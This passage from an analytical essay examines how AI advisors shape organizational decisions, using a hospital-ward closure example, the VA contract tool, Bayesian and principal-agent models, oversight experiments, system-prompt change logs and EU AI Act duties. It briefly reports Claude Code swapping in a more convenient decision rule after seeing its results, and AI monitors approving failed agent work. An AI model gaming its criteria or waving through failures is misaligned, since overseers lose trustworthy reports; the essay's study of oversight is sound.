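The tool's effect on the final decisions is also uncertain. Washington Technology's *Democrats raise alarm over AI-driven contract cuts at VA* (2025) reports that the department announced 585 terminations in March and attributed them to a "deliberative, multi-level review". ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts on Lavingia's list that had been cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device for cancer research.

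Two dozen is only about eight more than would be expected by chance. If the department had cancelled 600 of its 76,000 contracts at random, about 16 of them would have been among the 2,000 on the list. The true overlap may be much larger, since ProPublica had no reliable list of cancellations, but the public figures don't show that the tool determined which contracts ended. Some of the two dozen may already have been set to end before Lavingia wrote any code.

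The case is therefore good evidence that the person who configures an AI system can determine what it recommends by defining its terms, but weak evidence that those definitions determined what the department did. It also gives some support to the third view, because Lavingia chose the words, but the president had set the deadline and colleagues at DOGE wanted a longer list. An engineer who kept producing a short list might have been replaced.

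### What a steered answer is worth

Suppose the hospital director thinks there is a 30 percent chance that closing the rehabilitation ward would save money without harming patients. A neutral advisor reports that the evidence supports such claims in 80 percent of cases where they are true and 10 percent where they are false. If the analyst slants the request, the advisor reports support in 95 percent of true cases and 90 percent of false ones. These rates are invented for illustration, but the jump from 10 to 90 percent matches the size of the change in Claude Code's verdicts.

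Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the chance that the claim is true once the advisor has reported support:

chance = (prior × rate when true) / (prior × rate when true + (1 − prior) × rate when false)

It is easiest to follow with 100 such claims, of which 30 are true.

| | Neutral advisor | Steered advisor |
|---|---|---|
| True claims it supports | 24 of 30 | 28.5 of 30 |
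| False claims it supports | 7 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| All claims it supports | 31 | 91.5 |
| Chance that a supported claim is true | 24 / 31 = 77% | 28.5 / 91.5 = 31% |

Support from the neutral advisor should raise the director's belief from 30 to 77 percent, but support from the steered advisor should raise it only to 31 percent. The steered advisor gives much the same answer whether or not the claim is true. A director who knows about the steering can ignore the answer and lose only the help of a useful advisor.

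The harm comes when the director mistakes the steered advisor for the neutral one and so believes that a supported claim is 77 percent likely to be true, when the right figure is 31 percent. If the director acted on every supported claim, 63 of the 100 decisions would rest on a false claim, compared with 7 under the neutral advisor. The steered advisor also supports slightly more of the true claims, so a director who checked only for missed good proposals would conclude that the advisor had improved.

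A director who is unsure whether somebody has steered the advisor should hold a belief between those that steered and unsteered advice would justify. If steering is as likely as not, the advisor's support should raise the director's belief to only 43 percent. This applies even if the analyst asked a fair question, so an honest analyst loses influence when the director cannot tell whether the advice was steered.

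## Whether the decision-maker can notice and overrule

A director who could check the analyst's work would not have to guess whether somebody had steered the advisor. But checking takes time, and directors ask for a one-page note mainly to save time. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this problem to work out when a person with the right to decide actually makes the decision and when they only approve someone else's.

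### When the boss only signs

The model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, who looks for projects to propose. In the hospital, these are the director and the analyst. There are at least three projects, such as closing the ward, halving it or merging it with another, and they look alike until somebody investigates. For each person, at least one project is bad enough that choosing at random would be worse than doing nothing, which is worth zero to both.

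The director's favourite project is worth *B* to the director, and the analyst's favourite is worth *b* to the analyst. These may be different projects, since the analyst might prefer whatever is easiest to carry out or looks best on a CV. If the analyst's favourite goes ahead, the director gets on average a fraction α of *B*. If the director's favourite goes ahead, the analyst gets on average a fraction β of *b*. These fractions measure how far the two share interests, and when both are 1, each gains as much from the other's favourite as from their own.

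The director learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the analyst does with probability *e*. Otherwise, they learn nothing. Each decides how hard to try, and the disutility of effort, *g*ₚ(*E*) for the director and *g*ₐ(*e*) for the analyst, rises more and more steeply.

A director who knows the projects picks their own favourite, whatever the analyst proposes. If only the analyst knows, the director approves the analyst's proposal, because it is probably worth something and any other choice might be the disaster. If neither knows, nothing happens. The payoffs are therefore

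director's payoff = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*ₚ(*E*)

analyst's payoff = *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*ₐ(*e*)

The analyst has real authority when the analyst knows and the director doesn't, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose a capable analyst has an *e* of 0.9. If *E* is 0.2, the analyst effectively decides 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent of cases. If the director raises *E* to 0.6, the analyst decides only 36 percent.

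| | *E* = 0.2, *e* = 0.9 | *E* = 0.6, *e* = 0.9 | *E* = 0.6, *e* = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director decides | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Analyst effectively decides | 72% | 36% | 18% |
| Neither knows enough, so nothing happens | 8% | 4% | 22% |
| Director's payoff before the cost of checking, if α = 0.8 | 0.78*B* | 0.89*B* | 0.74*B* |

The last column shows why a director might sensibly choose not to check. The analyst's research changes the outcome only when the director doesn't already know the answer. The analyst therefore works up to the point where a little more effort costs as much as it is likely to bring in:

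(1 − *E*)*b* = *g*ₐ′(*e*)

When *E* rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the left side halves. If the analyst's effort halves too, *e* falls to 0.45. The director then does worse than before, even without counting the extra hours spent checking.

That result depends on the two sharing most of their interests. If α were 0.3, the same extra checking would raise the director's payoff from 0.42*B* to 0.65*B*, even though it discourages the analyst. Shared interests also make the 72 percent less alarming. In the simplest version of the model, α is the chance that both people prefer the same project, so with α at 0.8, only about 14 percent of cases end with the analyst getting a project that the director would have rejected.

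Aghion and Tirole distinguish their model from ordinary monitoring, where everybody knows in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzling money, and more monitoring makes people behave better. If the director redoes the analyst's research, the analyst has less reason to do any. But if the director only checks whether the analyst threw away four answers out of five, an honest analyst loses nothing, so this kind of checking should discourage initiative less.

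The model also gives reasons why *E* is often low. A director with many subordinates has less attention for each, and urgent decisions get only a cursory look. Aghion and Tirole find that the best-sized organization always leaves its boss somewhat overloaded, because an overloaded boss can credibly promise not to interfere. They also suggest, without formally modeling it, that a subordinate with different interests might delay a proposal so that the boss has less time to investigate. A director who receives the ward note the evening before the board meeting could take the lateness as a reason to read it more carefully.

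### What AI does to the two probabilities

An AI advisor most obviously raises *e*, because an analyst with a good language model can nearly always find something worth proposing. This gives the director less reason to check, so it is rational to read the notes less closely as they improve. In the model, the director's gain from knowing a little more is proportional to (1 − α*e*)*B*. With α at 0.8, raising *e* from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts this term from 0.60*B* to 0.28*B*.

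A more capable analyst also has less reason to help the director check. Suppose the analyst knows from the start which of the hospital's records are unreliable. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate gains from disclosing such information only if β is greater than *e*. An analyst who moderately shares the director's interests would disclose it at *e* = 0.5, but at *e* = 0.9 the analyst would have to share them almost completely, because a well-informed director would mostly interfere.

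But AI can also raise *E*, because the director can question the advisor directly. Checking may also discourage less effort, since a language model that does most of the searching won't search less thoroughly next month because the director overruled it today. The analyst could still read the output less carefully. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) describes a model in which a manager may refuse to hand decisions to an AI system that outperforms the employee, because the employee would then stop investing in judgment.

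Some writers treat the AI system itself as the agent. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that such a system has no interests of its own, which removes the usual source of conflict. But its owner can't write down the whole objective, and the system may rely on information the owner would have rejected. The advisor that can't see the readmissions database could therefore recommend something the director would not want, even though nobody gains from it.

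Aghion and Tirole's model fits badly when the analyst doesn't understand the advisor either. In it, people either know everything about the projects or know that they know nothing, and an ignorant analyst says so. An analyst with a language model can be wrong and confident. Suppose the analyst still brings a recommendation 90 percent of the time, but a quarter of these are mistaken. With *E* at 0.2, the director would then approve a mistake in 18 percent of cases. It would be odd to call this the analyst's real authority, since the analyst didn't want the mistake either. The Dutch intelligence officers were in much the same position when they copied out predictions they didn't understand.

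*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to AI, or hand it to AI and verify the result. AI improves the work of people who verify reliably. People who verify badly may still delegate to save effort, and their work gets worse, even though no one in the model is foolish or dishonest. The practical lesson depends on how well people verify, which researchers can measure.

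### How often people catch bad advice

For years governments assumed that people could notice and overrule an algorithm's mistakes. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by a computer, some insisted that officials keep their discretion, and some demanded "meaningful" human input. Green reviewed existing experiments and concluded that people could not do what these policies asked. They often deferred to bad advice and overrode good advice. Worse, putting an official in charge of the final decision could let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for a faulty algorithm.

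Green wanted agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of human oversight would work and then get public approval before using the algorithm. Almost five years later, Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, wrote that keeping a human in the loop was quickly becoming American policymakers' default safeguard for AI in government.

Newer experiments mostly support Green's pessimism about overruling. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, the AI's advice was right in 75 percent of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5 percent of all trials, and in about two thirds of those cases the advice was right. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they rejected about 39 percent of the wrong advice and 28 percent of the right advice. But accepting all the advice would have made them right in 75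 percent of trials, while their actual choices made them right in at most 64 percent.

The researchers also varied how much the interface showed about the advice. With one version, participants followed 68 percent of correct advice and overrode 44 percent of incorrect advice. With another, they followed 77 percent and overrode 35 percent. The second version made people more trusting but no better at spotting mistakes. A longer note with more charts might have the same effect on a director.

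Human judgment ought to be most useful where the AI is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 such questions, of which the model had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. One kind of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance. People adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not, but the assistance didn't clearly make them less accurate on those questions, perhaps because many would have got them wrong anyway.

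How the AI presents its help seems to matter more than how much it presents. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gave people different kinds of help with checking facts, again in cases where the AI had low confidence. The kinds that helped most when the AI was right did the most harm when it was wrong, so they gave no overall gain. One kind improved accuracy when the AI was right and made little difference when it was wrong (64.0 percent against 61.5). The researchers suggest that the search results and evidence may have been useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. For the ward, this would favour sending the director the occupancy figures before the recommendation, though the director still couldn't see what the advisor had never searched.

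### Trust that works until somebody steers

There is a respectable argument that the director should mostly just accept the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) generally favours having people and AI answer separately and then combining their answers. But it also shows that people who are poor at telling good advice from bad can do well by accepting it freely, if the AI is more accurate than they are. If a person alone is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, and their mistakes are unrelated, then

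accuracy with advice = *pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*qh*

Here *h* is the chance that a person who is wrong accepts correct advice, and *f* is the chance that a person who is right accepts incorrect advice. The formula applies to questions with two possible answers.

Suppose a director deciding alone would be right 70 percent of the time. A trusting director has *h* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.8, while a wary one has *h* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.4. These numbers and the advisor's accuracy rates in the table are invented.

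| | Neutral advisor, right 80% of the time | Steered advisor, right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Director without advice | 70% | 70% |
| Trusting director | 80% | 56% |
| Wary director | 76% | 64% |

When the advisor is neutral, a trusting director does better than a wary one. Once somebody steers the advisor, that trust harms the director's decisions, and even a wary director would do better with no advisor at all. Experience with good advice also makes people more trusting. Most experiments on overreliance involve unintentional errors, so they may make accepting advice look safer than it is in an organization where the operator wants a particular answer.

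### Looking without seeing

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a defect that caused no visible failure. The participants ran tests and looked at the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although how often they found defects varied widely between tasks.

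This is a problem for a director who relies on feeling uneasy when something is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a review, lists some signs people rely on instead. They take fluent writing or citations as evidence of accuracy. Experienced programmers may assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts usually save time, but they would also lead a director to trust an analyst's tidy, well-referenced note about the ward.

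People may not know how little they check. Participants in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) often said they would be more involved than they were. More involvement was also correlated with less complete work (−0.59). Careful checking may have caused this, but people whose work was going badly may also have stepped in more. Even experts could miss the model's subtle mistakes.

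In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with several AI agents on laboratory experiments. The person caught 12 percent of the agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26 percent in the third. The agents caught many of the others. The person was most useful where the results made no physical sense, for example when an agent had fitted a curve to data without a real peak. But the person often noticed these problems in charts that another agent had drawn, and an overseer who depends on someone else's charts can miss whatever they leave out.

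A director could ask a second AI to check the first. *CoworkerBench* (2026) had five leading models read the records of AI agents' simulated workdays and judge, without a list of things to check, whether each agent had handled the day well. Together the models let 2,979 failures pass. In 46 percent of these the model didn't address the failure, in 38 percent it described the act and called it acceptable, and in 15 percent it named a problem but approved the day anyway. A director would therefore probably learn more by asking the second AI "Does this note overlook patients who come back?" than "Is this note any good?", but to ask the first question, the director must already have noticed most of the problem.

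### When the advice comes through a colleague

In all these experiments, the person deciding saw the AI's work directly, with no broker who could reword the question, pick an answer or cut a caveat. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a director would catch a broker, and they probably make catching one look easier than it is.

In a study at a large consulting firm, 130 mid-level managers (HEC Paris, 2025) assessed briefs by junior analysts (The Irish Times, 2025). The analysts had used ChatGPT for some of the briefs, and the researchers told only some managers which ones. Managers preferred the briefs written with AI, but undervalued the analysts' effort when they knew about the AI use. HRreview's *Shadow adoption of AI ‘creates accountability challenges’ in consulting firms* adds that managers found it hard to tell when analysts had used AI, and that 44 percent suspected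 it when nobody disclosed it.

An analyst at that firm would do best to use ChatGPT without telling the managers. The managers would then not know to check for the mistakes language models tend to make. The study measured whether managers recognized AI use and how they rated the work, but not whether they caught bad advice.

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) examined advice from a human expert whose mistakes an AI system could correct. People trusted the arrangement less after seeing errors, and the researchers warn that users may keep holding the expert responsible even when AI visibly shapes the result. The Dutch police managers made the opposite mistake by crediting the map with their officers' work. Either mistake could lead a director who notices a bad recommendation to correct the wrong part of the process, replacing an analyst when the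 system prompt is at fault, or the reverse.

The missing case would not be hard to test. Researchers could ask some analysts to steer an AI's advice and others to pass it on faithfully, then count how often managers noticed the steering. They should also record how often managers wrongly accused an honest analyst, since a manager who rejects everything would catch all the steered advice.

### Bankers and the tools they took for granted

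Checking can also fail because of how colleagues divide the work. For *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide*, Anthony (2021) spent two years observing four groups in an investment bank. All four used software to produce financial analyses and had routines for deciding whether an analysis was trustworthy. A group could follow its routines without anyone understanding the calculations.

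In some groups, junior bankers assembled the data and ran the tools, and only senior bankers interpreted the results. Both juniors and seniors in these groups took the algorithms for granted. In the other groups, juniors also interpreted the results, and seniors commented on their reasoning and choices. Bankers in those groups were aware of the algorithms and understood how they could affect an analysis.

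The difference affected the groups' analyses. It also held back the careers of juniors in the groups that split the work. Those juniors learned to run a tool but not to understand its results, and their seniors judged the results without knowing what had gone into them. The arrangement looks efficient, and a senior person approves every piece of work.

At the hospital, the analyst runs the advisor and the director interprets the note, much as the Suburban radiologists came to read finished scans in their offices. Under the other arrangement, the analyst would explain what the recommendation means for the ward, and the director would ask why the analyst chose that question and those records. Neither would need to know how a language model works internally, which is presumably much harder to understand than the bankers' software was.

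Four groups in one bank can't prove that the division of work caused the difference. More curious seniors might both share the interpretation and understand their tools. But the division of work is a plausible cause, and the damage could grow if today's juniors become seniors without ever learning what to ask. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) raises the related worry that an agency finds it hard to take back what it delegated once AI has replaced human expertise. In the model's terms, a low *E* this year makes it more likely that *E* will be low in ten years.

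Staff turnover can disrupt these habits. *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work* (Anthony, 2018) found that departures prompted a group to change how it used a technology. Similarly, a hospital may not discover how much its analyst had been deciding until the analyst resigns.

### Answering for somebody else's decision

People sometimes notice that the advice is wrong and still can't do anything about it. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI or other automated systems to make or follow decisions. The interviews lasted about 90 minutes and took place at work, where participants demonstrated the system. Six worked in healthcare, five in banking, and five in jobs where a system allocated work or recommended decisions.

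The doctors could overrule their systems and considered it part of the job. They wanted help doing it well, such as a warning that scan quality might have affected the result, or the system's reason for rejecting another diagnosis.

The bankers had to tell customers whether an automated system had approved their loans. One said that "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it." Another described two friends in very similar situations. Only one got a loan, and all the banker could tell the other was "I don't know man, I'm sorry." Two branch managers recalled customers who had gone bankrupt because of medical insurance problems or natural disasters. The managers thought the system had missed these circumstances, but it gave them few ways to record an exception or change the result.

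Lee and colleagues call this accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that a worker remains accountable for an outcome after some or all of the authority has moved to the AI system. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, the boss can always overrule and chooses not to. The bankers may well have known enough to disagree, but they lacked the right to act on their disagreement.

Workers in the third group were in between. A recruiting director could follow the system's recommendation without explanation but had to explain any rejection to the team. "Choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending," the director said. In restaurants, a visitor checked whether the crew was following the automated schedule. One crew member said they would follow it for a while and then go back to doing what they wanted.

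One version of Aghion and Tirole's model fits the recruiting director. If the boss loses an amount *c* by reversing a project, the boss lets it stand unless stopping it would gain more than *c*. Aghion and Tirole had in mind the loss from halting work already under way, but an awkward meeting can have the same effect. The hospital board's requirement for an AI assessment of every closure also means the director loses something by rejecting a recommendation. The director will probably still reject one that would clearly hurt patients, but could easily accept one that seems only a little worse than the alternative, and those may be the cases where local knowledge helps most.

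Making recommendations somewhat harder to overrule may be justified, because the person overruling one may see only their own part of the work. A supply chain analyst complained that when colleagues ignored the system's plan, "it breaks everything for everyone else."

The interviews can't show how common any of this is. The examples of each kind of authority came mostly from a single line of work, so the bankers' frustration may be due as much to lending as to automation. The researchers also didn't interview the people who chose the systems. A bank might have removed its branch managers' discretion on purpose, perhaps because they had used it to favour some customers.

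## Which arrangements keep oversight with the accountable person

The bankers in those interviews needed more authority, but that would not have helped the Dutch police managers. They could always overrule their intelligence officers and didn't know there was anything to overrule. An arrangement that fixes one problem may do nothing for the other, so a hospital should work out what is likely to go wrong before it pays for a remedy.

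### When the operator replaces the answer

An analyst who stops trusting the advisor may start sending the director their own opinions instead of its answers, as the Dutch intelligence officers did with their crime map. The analyst's opinion may be better than the advisor's answer, so the hospital should not ban this. It could require the analyst to attach the advisor's unedited answer and sign any additions. A director who disagreed with the note would then know whether the fault was in the advisor's answer or the analyst's additions.

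The note should also show the estimates and the decision rule beside the verdict. In the steering experiments, a slanted request could reverse an AI agent's verdicts while barely changing its estimates, so someone who saw both had a chance of noticing. Suppose the board decides, before anyone runs the advisor, to count closing the ward as supported only if at least four of five runs estimate yearly savings of $350,000 or more (the figures are invented). The analyst then attaches all five runs.

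| Run | Estimated yearly saving | Advisor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $420,000 | Close the ward |
| 2 | $390,000 | Close the ward |
| 3 | $340,000 | Keep twelve beds |
| 4 | $310,000 | Close the ward |
| 5 | $280,000 | Keep twelve beds |

Three of the five verdicts favour closure, but only two runs reach the board's figure, so the evidence fails the test. The director can also see that the advisor recommended closure in run 4 but keeping twelve beds in run 3, even though the saving was larger in run 3. Something other than money must be affecting the verdicts, and the director can ask the advisor what it is.

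Somebody other than the analyst should write the rule before the results are in, because Claude Code once introduced a more convenient rule after seeing its results. But the experiments tested only AI agents, so they can't show whether a busy director would study a table like this one or skip to the last column.

A more ambitious approach shows how the answer depends on the framing of the question. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang et al., 2026) points out that language models make hidden decisions when they answer open-ended questions. A model asked whether we should fear death might reply that fear is natural but not useful, which answers a different question. Statisticians have a similar problem when defensible choices about the same data lead to different results. Some run every reasonable combination of choices and report how the conclusion varies, which they call a multiverse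 analysis.

Ye and colleagues' system does something similar with ideas by presenting a question as a series of decisions, each with several options. Every path through them leads to an answer. The director might first have to choose whether to aim for a balanced budget this year or a lower cost of care per patient over several years. After reaching a recommendation, the director could go back, choose the other aim and see whether the new recommendation would keep the ward open.

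One AI agent builds this tree of decisions, another checks it and a third repairs the faults. The checks test whether

- each step has a clear effect;
- each step does only what its option tells the user;
- the options really differ;
- no option contradicts an earlier choice;
- no reasonable option is missing;
- each question follows naturally from the last.

The check for missing options would matter most for the ward. A checker might find that nobody had considered keeping the ward open with two more nurses. But if the informatics head's instruction against recommending new staff also applied to the checker, it could easily miss the same option as the advisor.

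In a trial, 15 people used the system to think about philosophy, poetry, or how an AI assistant should answer risky requests. They said it helped them see the decisions behind an answer and explore alternatives. But they had first worked on the same kind of task in a more ordinary way, so some of the benefit may have come from a second attempt. Ye and colleagues calibrated the system with only one expert in each field and did not test it on a management decision or with an operator who wanted a particular answer.

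The philosophy trees averaged 60 decisions and 140 answers. A director who asked for one page is unlikely to explore all that. The analyst could pick out the two or three decisions that change the recommendation, but the director would again be relying on the analyst's selection.

A second, independent query takes less effort. Someone who hasn't seen the analyst's note, perhaps the head nurse, asks the advisor the board's question, and both answers go to the director. The table shows what this might achieve for the 100 claims in the earlier illustration. It keeps the same rates for neutral and steered queries, and assumes that the second query is always neutral and that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first.

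| | Analyst asks neutrally | Analyst steers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the analyst's query supports | 31 | 91.5 |
| Share of these that are true | 77% | 31% |
| Claims both queries support | 19.9 | 29.1 |
| Share of these that are true | 96% | 78% |

If the analyst steers, requiring both queries to agree before acting raises the share of accepted claims that are true from 31 to 78 percent. The second query alone would give 77 percent, so it accounts for nearly all of the gain. If the analyst is honest, requiring agreement means the director makes fewer mistakes but misses more good proposals, because both queries support only about 19 of the 30 true claims, while one query supports 24.

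In practice the mistakes would be related. Both queries use the same model, system prompt and records, so an advisor without access to readmissions will omit them both times, and the director may take the agreement as confirmation. A second query checks the analyst but not the informatics head. To check both, the head nurse would have to put the same files into a tool that someone else had configured. The arithmetic also doesn't show what a real director would do with two conflicting answers. Finding that out would require an experiment.

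### When the decision-maker stops using the tool

A director who never uses the advisor can't learn where it goes wrong, but has a reason to avoid it when an analyst knows more about it, as the radiologists at Suburban avoided their scanner. The obvious remedy is for the director to use the advisor personally, though not for every decision. Once a month, the director could give the advisor the records from an old case, such as those from before the hospital closed a clinic two years ago, and compare its advice with what happened. Practising alone avoids embarrassment, and using an old case gives immediate feedback.

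The analyst could teach the director instead. MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues* cites research by Matthew Beane showing that senior professionals often turn to juniors for help with new technology, because juniors are closest to the work. According to MIT Sloan, this has served companies well in the past. Companies expect new employees to experiment, and new employees have fewer habits to unlearn.

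Katherine Kellogg and colleagues concluded from their interviews with junior consultants that having junior staff teach senior colleagues no longer works well enough for generative AI. The consultants had one or two years of experience, while the managers they might have taught had at least five. MIT Sloan gives two examples of how the consultants' advice differed from experts' advice.

| Problem | Junior consultants' advice | Experts' advice |
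|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate output | Use AI to add to people's work, not to create it from scratch | Have leaders choose uses where the risk of errors is acceptable |
| Unchecked results | Train users to validate them | Use models that provide links to sources |

The juniors mostly suggested things they can do themselves, while the experts' suggestions can only be carried out by someone who chooses the system or decides where the organization uses it. A director who learns about AI from the analyst may therefore pick up good habits without hearing about the choices that only a director can make, such as refusing to use the advisor for closures until it has access to readmissions data.

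The juniors' advice wasn't necessarily wrong. The Decoder found that their answers showed a basic understanding of what can go wrong with generative AI, but considered their suggestions too reliant on individual judgment or not systemic enough. The experts' advice has weaknesses too, since a link to a source helps only if somebody opens it.

An analyst may also have reasons not to teach the director well. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a capable subordinate usually loses influence when the boss becomes better informed. The researcher Hila Lifshitz-Assaf puts the responsibility on senior people, who she thinks trust juniors too much. "You are still the leader; you're responsible, you're accountable," she told MIT Sloan.

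The interviews are a good reason not to leave the teaching to juniors, but they don't show that hands-on use works better. Hands-on use could even backfire if a few impressive answers made the director more trusting. The hospital should deliberately include old cases that the advisor got wrong, which would be the best protection against that.

### When instructions change unseen

The informatics head can rewrite the advisor's instructions, and the director may read the result without knowing they changed. The hospital could require a second person, ideally from a clinical department, to approve every change. A log would record the old and new wording, who asked for the change, who approved it and why. The software should block unapproved changes, because people can bypass a review process, as someone at xAI did to edit Grok's prompt.

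A log also lets people see where a series of small edits is heading. At Veterans Affairs, anyone who read all the corrections to the contract tool's prompt in sequence might have noticed that the corrections could only lengthen the list.

Approval and logging deal only with the wording of a system prompt, and researchers disagree about how well that wording controls a model. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and sorted the papers' claims into eight goals, such as stability, security and performance. For every goal, some papers claimed that prompts help and others reported problems. For example, some studies found that setting explicit priorities kept models consistent, while others found that models lost track of their instructions in long conversations or followed lower-ranking instructions more reliably than higher-ranking ones.

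The review also finds that government policy assumes readers can tell from a prompt what its author intended and predict what the model will do. Neumann and colleagues conclude that neither assumption reliably holds. They warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a prompt appears to satisfy a principle but the system doesn't behave accordingly. For example, the hospital's board might approve the sentence "Give full weight to patients' interests" and feel reassured, although the advisor still has no data on patients who come back.

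The review collects claims and does not measure how often prompts fail, and many of the models in the papers it covers are now old. Newer models probably follow instructions better, but Neumann and colleagues argue that better models won't solve the problem by themselves. The board's sentence suggests why, since even a perfectly obedient model would have to decide what "full weight" means.

They recommend testing prompts against clear thresholds before release. The hospital could keep 20 past proposals and run each one several times under the old and new instructions. If the new wording changed more recommendations than ordinary variation between runs would explain, the hospital would delay the new instructions until somebody found out why.

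Neumann and colleagues also suggest giving specialists the job of turning policy aims into prompts and checking their effects. That would create another configurer, who would be checking their own work. The hospital would do better to have one person write the prompts and another test them.

Few governments have dealt with this, and Neumann and colleagues found only eight policy documents that explicitly address system prompts. In one, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency describes a trial in which language models evaluate procurement applications, with controls on changes to the models, prompts and data sets. The hospital should log changes to all three, because the advice could change when OpenAI replaces the model or the informatics head disconnects a database, even if the prompt stays the same. The European Union's voluntary code for providers of general-purpose models asks them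 to show evaluators the system prompt, but doesn't require change logs or new tests after an update.

A companion study, *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), surveyed 109 users of AI systems and found that 89 percent wanted some transparency about system prompts. Sixty percent wanted information when they first used a system, and 55 percent wanted it when the system changed. Twenty-seven percent preferred to see the full prompt, while 23 percent preferred a summary. Most wanted some control, but only 8 percent wanted to edit prompts without restriction. Seventy-three percent considered the security risks of publishing prompts a valid concern.

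This suggests the hospital should send the director a short notice when the instructions change, with the full text available on request. But the survey asked ordinary users what they wanted, and people who ask for notices don't always read them. A director who gets one for every minor correction will soon stop reading them, so the hospital might send them only when tests show that a change affects recommendations.

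The same study used xAI's public log of changes to Grok's prompt to trace several edits within one week of July 2025. On July 9 xAI deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 12 it added a similar one. Outsiders could see from the log that the company had changed its mind twice, but not how much either edit had changed Grok's answers.

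### When one person becomes irreplaceable

If only the informatics head understands how the advisor works, the director will find it hard to argue with them and even harder to replace them. Rotating operators reduces this dependence. Two analysts could take turns preparing the director's notes, and at each handover the new one could rerun an old question to see whether the answer looked like the note. Some banks similarly make employees in sensitive jobs take two uninterrupted weeks of leave, so that a stand-in may discover anything they have been hiding.

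A small hospital with nobody to rotate with the informatics head could still ask the head to write down every setting and the reason for it, including why the advisor can't use the readmissions database. Once a year, while the head is on holiday, a stand-in could try to rebuild the advisor from these notes. According to Neumann and colleagues, the UK government similarly asks public projects, in its ethics framework for data and AI, to document their models, data sets and system prompts, and to ensure that operators understand how the system works in different situations.

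The evidence for rotation is indirect. Hickson's theory predicts that people lose power when others can take over their work, and Anthony found that departures led a group of bankers to change how they used a technology. A proper test would compare offices that rotate their operators with offices that do not, and neither Hickson nor Anthony made that comparison.

Rotation also gives each analyst less practice, and people learn a tool by using it. In the scanner model, technologists who got little practice stayed dependent on the radiologists. If the hospital switched analysts every month, it might end up with two beginners and a director who had to trust whichever one was on duty. Turns of a year would give them time to learn but also time to become hard to replace, and nobody knows what length is best.

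Rotation within a department also doesn't weaken the department. The Dutch intelligence officers were easy to replace, yet the managers still depended on their office for advice. If the hospital is worried about the planning department as a whole, it should give some of the turns to staff from nursing or finance.

### When blame falls on whoever has least control

If closing the ward turns out badly, people may blame the analyst, whose name is on the note, for an omission that began with the informatics head. The hospital could reduce this risk by making each person responsible in advance for what they control. The informatics head would be responsible for the instructions and data, the analyst for asking a fair question and reporting the answers fully, and the director for the decision. The director should also be responsible for asking what the advisor couldn't see. Otherwise, dividing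 the responsibility would just give the director more people to blame.

The board could also make the advice easier to reject by requiring a one-sentence reason for accepting it as well as for rejecting it. The recruiting director whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had to justify rejecting a recommendation but not following it. The requirement would be easy to try at one hospital and compare with another, although people might copy the same sentence every time.

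The European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, which include many that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under the current rules, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on them, interpret their output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

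The European Commission's *Article 26* page covers deployers, the organizations that use high-risk systems. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. It must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, and keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months. A hospital's logs might show the four answers that an analyst discarded.

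These duties could help the bankers less than they seem to. A bank that makes a branch manager the overseer of a high-risk lending system must let the manager reverse the system's decisions. But Article 26 leaves deployers free to organize their own staff, so the bank could appoint an overseer at head office and leave the branch manager to deal with the customer. Neither article requires the overseer to be the person who formally makes the decision, and neither prevents an informatics head from overseeing a system they configured.

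These duties probably would not apply to the hospital's advisor, because the Act's list of high-risk uses mostly covers decisions about individuals, not wards. They probably would apply if the hospital used the same model to rank applicants for nursing jobs. The hospital could still adopt the duties voluntarily for the ward, and would do well to name an overseer who did not set up the advisor.

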